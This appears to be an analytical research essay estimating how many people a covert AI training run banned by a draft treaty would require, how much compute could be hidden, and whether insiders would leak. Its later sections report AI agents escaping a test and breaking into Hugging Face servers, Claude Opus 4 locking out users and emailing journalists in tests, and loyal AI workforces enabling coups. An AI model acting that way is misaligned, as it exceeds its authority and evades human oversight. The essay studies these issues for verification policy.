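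No such agreement exists yet, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and, outside monitored sites, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 H100-equivalents).

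An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would pass the treaty's limit in about 23 days. A run using 100,000 of them for four months would use about 500 times the limit. Both runs would violate the treaty, but they would need very different numbers of people.

### The jobs and what each one reveals

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A large training run also needs data, a building full of chips and someone to pay for it.

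| Job | Work | What the worker would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Choosing the model's design and training method | The purpose |
| Training software | Writing the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips | The scale of the run, and so the purpose |
| Evaluation | Measuring what the model can do | That the model is more capable than the rules allow |
| Data | Collecting and filtering text and other material | That somebody is training a model |
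| Hardware operation | Keeping the chips, network and cooling running | How many chips there are and how hard they work |
| Chip supply, construction and power | Buying the chips, building the site and connecting it to the grid | That a data centre exists |
| Finance | Paying for all this | The cost and, for whoever approves it, the purpose |

It would be hard to hide the run's purpose from the people in the first three rows. Chan and colleagues note that engineers watch large training runs for signs of failure and step in when problems arise, often by rule of thumb. An engineer who did not know what the model was for could hardly make those decisions well.

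Whether the others count as insiders depends on the law. Data centres are legal today, so an electrician who wires one knows nothing damaging. Under the draft treaty, an undeclared data centre would itself be a violation, so the same electrician would be a partial-knowledge insider if he could tell the building was full of AI chips.

But he might not know that the site was undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors could ask employees to compare what their company has declared with what they have seen. An operator who doesn't know what the chips are computing could then report that there are twice as many as the company declared. Interviewing everyone would be impractical at the largest firms in the supply chain, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each.

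### Hundreds of names on a model

Companies rarely publish the size of the team that trained a model, but some credit its members by name. Scher and colleagues collected the numbers for six models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Company | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
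| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

All six lists name more than "dozens" of people, though the three Chinese companies credited far fewer than the American ones. A list can overstate the team because it may cover a whole family of models and include people who helped for a week. It can also leave out most of the people who run the data centre.

The six lists add up to 2,708 people. Anthropic, xAI and some other companies publish too little detail to be counted, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a common belief in the field and a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" was "sub-150".

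Luan was estimating how many such people exist worldwide, not how many a project needs. But the size of the pool matters to anyone looking for a covert project. If a project recruited 30 of Luan's 150, a fifth of the best-known people in the field would stop publishing or leave their jobs, and somebody might notice, as Flyorov noticed the missing papers on nuclear fission. If it recruited 30 people from a pool of 5,000, their moves would be much harder to tell apart from ordinary job changes. The draft treaty would have officials track where researchers in restricted fields work.

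A ban would also shrink the pool of willing recruits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a rough guess that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the same percentages applied to the 5,000 technical staff, 50 to 500 people would still be willing, spread over every illegal project in the world. Scher calls the percentages speculative. A government that ran its own project could also order people to join.

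### Retraining GPT-4 with ten people

In April 2025, OpenAI published a discussion among staff who had built GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Chief executive Sam Altman asked how few people could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, and the engineers answered five to ten. *OpenAI engineers* (Fedotkin, 2025) reports that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's resources.

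Part of the saving comes from tools that already exist. One of the engineers said that retraining models of GPT-4's class used much of the same material as GPT-4.5. But *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, reports that OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4.

The rest comes from not having to search for ideas that work. Suppose a new model needs five improvements over the last one, only one idea in ten works, and trying an idea takes six person-months. The team must then try about 50 ideas, which takes 300 person-months, or 25 people for a year. A team that already knows which five ideas work needs only 30 person-months, or two or three people for a year. These numbers are invented, but any field in which most ideas fail will have this kind of gap.

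The search also needs chips. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones, so a team has to test the promising ones on many chips. The early experiments can be very small, though. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

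OpenAI's estimate is low for a covert project. The engineers were imagining OpenAI's own experts using its software and data, in a data centre that other people kept running. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and repeating it would not give anyone a secret lead in AI.

A training run by a team of ten could still break the draft treaty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the treaty's limit. A regulator who wants to catch every run above the limit therefore has to worry about teams of ten, while one who fears that a rival will secretly build the world's best AI is looking for a much larger team.

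### When AI does the research

AI models now do some of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind also reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

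The two figures measure different things and do not contradict each other. One person can steer dozens of code changes in a day, so 88% of changes needing a human doesn't mean that humans do 88% of the work. What matters for headcount is how much time people spend supervising. Let N be the number of people a project would need without AI, a the share of the work that AI leads, and v the time it takes to supervise a task as a fraction of the time it would take to do it. Then

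people needed = N × (1 − a + a × v)

For a project that would otherwise need 50 people:

| Share of work led by AI | Supervision takes a fifth of the time | Supervision takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 26% | 40 | 44 |
| 90% | 14 | 28 |
| All | 10 | 25 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's level of automation would shrink a team of 50 by at most ten people. Another of the company's findings also supports a modest reduction. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If output rises in proportion to staff, a company that is less than twice as productive still needs more than half its people to keep up its old pace.

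The number of people needed could fall quickly. Anthropic had its model choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The model's judgement matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Choosing the next step is much of what senior researchers do, and they are the hardest people for a covert project to recruit.

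AI workers would also change who could leak the secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Nobody at Volkswagen secured that kind of loyalty, even from engineers who had spent their careers there. According to Scher, AI systems are easy to copy and harder for inspectors to find than human researchers, but inspectors could monitor them closely with less objection than if they were monitoring employees.

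Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies count their researchers as one of 14 measures of automation. They consider this fairly easy and suggest that outsiders could estimate the numbers from public sources. They also recommend tracking how companies use their computing power and how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of people.

These records could help find a covert project, but a headcount alone would be ambiguous. If a laboratory's research staff falls from 400 to 300, AI may have replaced a hundred people, or the hundred may be working on something undeclared. Records of computing use would help distinguish the two, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the number of employees a company claims with the normal number for the work, but automation weakens this check because nobody will know what is normal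 while it changes every few months.

### How much computing power could be hidden

The number of people needed to build and run the data centre depends mostly on its size, and automation does little to reduce it. By 2025, the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

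Building a data centre takes far more people than running it. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders, labourers, and heating and cooling technicians among the workers needed. A single campus in Mississippi employed roughly 3,000 people during construction, according to Allwork.Space (2025). Salon (2026) reports that finished data centres provide very few jobs for their size, which is one reason local people oppose them.

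The power figures below are based on about one megawatt (MW) per thousand H100s. The staff numbers are guesses because data centres vary widely.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Operating staff | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 | Dozens |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 20 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 million | 1,500 MW | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how large a data centre must be before outsiders can find it. Satellites reliably identify unconcealed data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like any other commercial building. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They based the 10 MW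 figure on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

They add that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. This makes inspectors' work harder, because a site too small for a satellite to recognize also has few employees who could report it.

The number of chips unaccounted for limits how large a hidden site could be. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary small buyers, so the number actually hidden is probably well below that upper limit.

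A second estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends, rather than forecasts, a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly and under mutual inspection. The group estimated with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. A reader quotes these figures in the discussion under a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

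That is more than the roughly one million chips missing today, but there will be many more chips by 2029. It would also have needed 1,500 MW with H100s, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, though newer chips should need less. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%, which is slightly above the top of the quoted range and therefore close to a worst case.

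A covert project would be slow because it would have such a small share of the world's chips. AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, self-improving AI would take about six times as long to reach a given level (80% range: 3.5 to 8 times). According to Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks a covert project would take more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself.

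Automation reduces the number of people who must keep the secret, but if the project also runs more slowly, the extra time offsets part of that gain. Fifteen people keeping a secret for ten years accumulate 150 person-years, the same as 75 people over two years. At the filter firm's leak rate of 1% per person-year, either group has a 78% chance of at least one leak.

### Low, middle and high headcounts

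The three cases below differ mainly in what the project is trying to achieve.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Repeat a known result just above the treaty's limit | Reach new results near the frontier | Overtake the leading companies |
| H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 million |
| Full-knowledge insiders | 15 | 75 | 360 |
| Partial-knowledge insiders | 20 | 1,200 | 6,500 |
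| Total | 35 | About 1,300 | About 6,900 |

The low case takes the top of the OpenAI engineers' estimate, ten people, and adds five to lead the project, test the model and approve the spending. Ten operators and ten people in purchasing, accounting and data see only fragments of the project, which brings the total to 35. This assumes the organization already has the chips, the software and experts as good as OpenAI's. If it lacked any of these, it would need more than 35 people.

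The middle case starts with the average of the three shortest contributor lists, about 180 people. Subtracting a fifth for automation leaves roughly 150. Half of them (a guess) know that the run is forbidden, and the other half work on data or software that could serve a legal model. The other partial-knowledge insiders are 1,000 builders, 100 operators and 25 people in supply and finance.

The high case uses the average of the three longest lists, about 720 people, and assumes that automation doesn't reduce that number. Again, half of them know the purpose. The case also includes 5,000 builders, 1,000 operators and 140 people in supply and finance. Only a government could plausibly do this in secret, and the total would still be about a tenth of the workforce that Alibek gave for the Soviet germ weapons programme.

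"Dozens of engineers" is therefore a fair estimate of how many people would know the purpose in the middle case. It is too high for a team that repeats an old result, and much too low for the number of people who would see part of a large project. The middle case has 75 full-knowledge insiders, based on a guess that half the technical staff know the purpose. If all of them worked it out, as Domaradskij thought nearly everyone at Biopreparat had, there would be 150.

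More automation would change the mix of staff more than the total. If AI led 90% of the technical work and supervision took a fifth of the time, the middle case would need about 50 technical staff, of whom 25 would know the purpose. The project would still need its builders and operators, so the total would fall by less than a tenth. In the formula for divided knowledge, K would drop by two-thirds while U would hardly change. An inspector would then have far fewer engineers to interview and more reason to interview electricians and chip dealers.

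## Would a covert training team leak?

People who expect a covert project to fail usually argue that training a frontier model takes many insiders, each with some chance of leaking every year, so a large team will probably leak within a few years. They also expect that someone able to act will believe the leak and act before the project has achieved its aim.

The headcounts weaken the start of this argument. A training run that repeats an old result might need only 15 insiders with full knowledge, compared with 75 for a project near the frontier and 360 for one that tries to overtake the leading companies. The rest of the argument depends on how readily AI researchers leak and how quickly anyone responds.

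### The leak rates the argument needs

Suppose that a regulator wants a 90% chance of at least one leak within t years. Setting the simple model's formula, 1 − exp(−Npt), to 0.9 and solving for p gives

p = ln 10 / (N × t) ≈ 2.303 / (N × t)

For 50 insiders and three years, that is 2.303 divided by 150, or about 1.5% per person per year.

| Insiders | Leak rate needed for 90% in three years | Leak rate needed for 90% in ten years |
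|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.46% |
| 300 | 0.26% | 0.08% |

The next table gives the chance of at least one leak in three years for teams of the same sizes, using leak rates from the earlier cases.

| Source of the leak rate | Rate per year | 10 insiders | 50 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes's highest (FBI forensics) | 0.0245% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 20% |
| Biopreparat | 0.03% | 0.9% | 5% | 25% |
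| Los Alamos | 0.2% | 6% | 26% | 83% |
| Volkswagen, from its one known leak | 0.28% | 8% | 34% | 92% |
| Daihatsu | 0.56% | 15% | 57% | 99% |
| Volkswagen, upper bound | 0.83% | 22% | 71% | over 99% |
| Theranos | 3% | 59% | 99% | over 99% |

With ten insiders, none of the cases gives close to a 90% chance of a leak. With 300, all four company rates give more than 90%, but the Soviet rate gives far less. With 50, the chance depends almost entirely on which case the team resembles. It is 71% at Volkswagen's upper bound, the highest leak rate reasonably compatible with 40 engineers staying silent for nine years, and under 4% at Grimes's highest rate.

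The true rate could be higher than even the Volkswagen figure. The looser bound of about 1.7%, which allows for engineers who learned the secret late, implies a 92% chance that a group of 50 people would leak. The rate of about 0.05%, which allows for frauds that never came out, implies only a 7% chance.

### Why AI researchers might talk more

Some AI researchers think their work might kill them, a fear nobody at Volkswagen had about the engine software. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter online. More than 100 million people viewed it within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Coxon feared AI would escape human control. A covert training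 run would be hard to carry out without people who had Coxon's skills, because pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

But Coxon published an opinion about lawful work at a well-known company, which takes less courage than revealing a project that a government has classified. People with such fears are also less likely to join a forbidden project, so its staff would probably worry less than the field as a whole.

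The workforce is small enough to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier development. They also know one another. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a former OpenAI researcher's description of a small circle in San Francisco who work on the same problems and spend weekends together. Friends in such a circle might notice when somebody stops talking about work. But Beri and Baker argue that a whistleblower in a close-knit industry also has more to lose socially, which would discourage leaks. Both effects are probably real.

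AI researchers also change jobs often. Coxon worked for two rival companies in three years, while James Liang stayed at Volkswagen for 34. People who leave still know the secret. If a team of 50 replaces a quarter of its members every year, about 88 people will know the secret after three years, and they will have kept it for a total of about 206 person-years, compared with 150 if no one left. However, a covert project might not let people leave so freely.

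Money could make leaking more attractive. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and, by Scher's figures, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend a higher share for AI whistleblowers, because researchers may give up unusually lucrative careers. They cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. At the SEC's percentages, an award that large would require a penalty of between $333 million and $1 billion.

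A company might pay such a penalty, but a government caught breaking a treaty probably would not, so other governments would have to fund the reward. For insiders in an authoritarian country, asylum for the whistleblower's whole family, which Scher proposes, may matter more than money, since the state could punish relatives left behind.

### Why they might stay silent

Under a ban, everyone who knowingly worked on a frontier training run would be an offender, like Volkswagen's engineers. Guilt may keep some of them quiet, but between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had taken part in the wrongdoing.

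National loyalty is probably a stronger restraint on leaking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as simple and nearly ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the Americans were cheating too. A researcher who believes the same of a rival country can see secret AI work as defence.

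Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted a lifelong promise not to criticise it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), refusing to sign put at risk nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo had already earned. Kokotajlo refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

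### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 showed how risky it can be to talk to outsiders, even those the company has invited in. That July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also gives the researchers' side. Korbak said the reason given was the way he had communicated with METR,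 although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The three say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives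 wrote to Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, employees now have reason to hesitate before raising a concern with an outside evaluator. The researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The lawmakers' letter, citing the *New York Times*, also describes an earlier warning that stayed inside the company. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

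### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's study is the closest thing to direct evidence on who might report a covert AI project. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic articles to record 58 facts about the person, the organization and the wrongdoing.

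| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Insiders of the organization | At least 90% |
| Understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| First reported within a year of finding out | At least 67% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43% to 57% |
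| Received death threats | 13% to 23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven.

The study cannot be used to estimate a leak rate, because it includes only people who spoke up and whose reports had some effect. Estimating p also requires knowing how many of their colleagues knew the same things and said nothing. Beri and Baker gathered what they could about such colleagues but found it too patchy to publish. Their sample also over-represents famous cases, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous. With only 30 cases, a share of 50% could easily be 35% or 65% in a larger sample.

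The moral motives may also be overstated, since whistleblowers look better if they claim to have acted on principle. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study in which drug-industry whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. If conscience matters this much, a project is more likely to leak if its staff consider it wrong than if it is merely illegal.

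Most of the famous whistleblowers reported within a year of finding out about the wrongdoing, which fits Ross's suggestion that the risk of a leak is greatest early on. Someone who has worked on a covert run for three years may therefore be much less likely to talk than the simple model implies. Nearly all of the whistleblowers also understood the wrongdoing as a whole, which suggests that a project's engineers are more likely to report it than its electricians. However, a builder whose tip led to a quiet inspection would be unlikely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

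### What the law protects

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Other federal laws protect private-sector staff who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but these seldom include AI risks. Most state laws protect only reports of law-breaking, though New York's is an exception.

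Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would give AI company employees the broader protection for reports of danger. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August 2026. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Coxon's letter united three senators with opposing views on AI behind one safety bill, but wider talks had stalled by the end of September.

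California's SB 53 protects warnings about AI dangers only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and everyone who builds or runs a data centre.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the act. The directive forbids retaliation and covers contractors and former staff. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would offer little protection to someone inside a government's secret project.

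Under current American law, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous often has no violation to report. A treaty banning large training runs would close that gap once it was written into national law. The training run itself would be the violation, and a photograph of an undeclared AI data center could prove it. But all these laws restrain employers, so they do not help an insider whose own government ordered the project and regards the report as treason.

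### Asking people instead of waiting for them

Whistleblowers also need somebody to read what they send. Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, and to advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They warn against repeating the SEC's understaffing. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and only 47 people received an award. Critics say only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which works out to at least 500 each.

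Inspectors can also question people directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests doing the same with AI researchers. Suppose that 50 of the world's 20,000 relevant researchers work on a covert project, and that inspectors interview a tenth of the 20,000 each year. They would interview about five insiders a year. If each of those interviews has a 5% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 54%. Waiting for insiders to come forward would work as well only if each had about a 0.5% chance of doing so per year.

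The 5% figure is invented, and a government could keep its secret researchers off the interview list. If interviewers also wrongly suspected 5% of honest people, 2,000 interviews a year would cast suspicion on about 100 innocent researchers. Lie detectors may not help much. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take lie detector tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

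Scher also proposes that AI organizations regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. This is a sensible way to counter diffusion of responsibility, because nobody who signs can leave the matter to a colleague. At Daihatsu, a survey of every employee helped uncover falsifications that a hotline had missed. Scher would add sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a covert project. These might catch few people, but any researcher who received a real offer would have to wonder whether it was a sting.

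### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two leading AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

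Evaluators are insiders whose job is to report, and outsiders are likely to believe them. If each of six evaluators had a 10% chance per year of noticing and reporting a hidden training run, together they would add about as much risk of exposure as 60 employees who each had a 1% chance per year of leaking. They could also provide the independent checks that most of the earlier cases lacked.

But the companies invited these evaluators and set the terms of their access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, whether or not the operator wants them. Scher proposes full-time auditors of that kind for AI. They could watch only organizations that the authorities know about, so they would be most useful for detecting an undeclared training run inside a known company. Governments would still depend on defectors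 and intelligence agencies to find another government's secret laboratory.

### Smuggled chips

The trade in smuggled AI chips is an existing illicit network in the same industry. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about a third of China's AI computing power and more than six times what a covert project would need in the middle case.

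Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, though both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

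The smuggling network must include at least hundreds of people. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. Everyone who follows the subject therefore knows smuggling happens, but the best estimate of its size is uncertain by a factor of more than five. Large illicit networks can stay partly hidden because a leak about one deal reveals little about the others.

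This is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the distributors had little reason to hide from reporters. A training run is also a single project, and one informed engineer could describe most of it. Epoch AI assumed, rather than measured, that investigators find about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on the estimate that one-third of corporate frauds are discovered, so its result can't serve as independent support for that estimate.

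### Would the AI agents talk?

If AI agents do much of the research, they too will know what the project is for. In tests, some have reported wrongdoing. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that when testers gave the model evidence of serious misconduct by its users, control of a computer and an instruction to take initiative, it often locked the users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

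*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested how often models from several developers reported staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complex task or when given more tools and a detailed workflow. A covert training project would involve complex tasks and detailed workflows, so these results give little reason to expect reports from its agents. The tests used 2025 models in invented situations, and newer models may behave differently.

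A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions would be closer to one insider than to a thousand independent ones, because they tend to make the same choice. Anyone who received a report from one of these agents would also have to decide whether the agent had misunderstood its task or invented the evidence.

### Soon enough to matter

A leak helps only if somebody can act on it before the project reaches its goal. At both Theranos and Volkswagen, about a year and a half passed between the first evidence reaching regulators and the secret coming out. If a project lasts T years and outsiders need D years to respond, only leaks in the first T − D years are useful:

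chance of a leak in time = 1 − exp(−Np(T − D))

Take 75 insiders, a leak rate of 0.5% and a delay of a year and a half.

| Length of the project | Chance of any leak | Chance of a leak in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 0% |
| 3 years | 68% | 43% |
| 10 years | 98% | 96% |

The delay also raises the leak rate the original argument needs. With 50 insiders over three years, a 90% chance of a leak in time requires a rate of about 3.1% a year instead of 1.5%, roughly the rate at Theranos. If outsiders believe only half of all leaks, the required rate doubles again.

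The length of a covert project therefore matters as much as the number of people it needs. If it takes more than a decade, as the AI Futures Project expects, even fairly discreet insiders would probably give it away. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company that already has enormous computing power and uses AI to speed up its own research. The decisive period might then last only a few months, too short for society to notice and respond. Most of the data centres would already exist, so satellite images would show little new.

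An insider who raised the alarm during those months might not be believed. The essay predicts that the public would dismiss a claim such as "our AI can massively speed up research" as hype, because people in the industry make such claims all the time. It predicts a better reception for reports that an AI has caused real harm. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of the model at work, and the essay's author replies that this makes credible warnings somewhat more likely. Snowden's experience supports the reader's point, and so does Coxon's in a different way, since 100 million views did not keep the Senate talks going for a month.

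Governments can't do much about how loyal a rival's engineers are, but they can decide in advance who will check a tip and how soon. In the three-year example, cutting the delay from 18 months to three months raises the chance of a leak in time from 43% to 64%. The insiders' leak rate would have to rise from 0.5% to about 0.9% to have the same effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.
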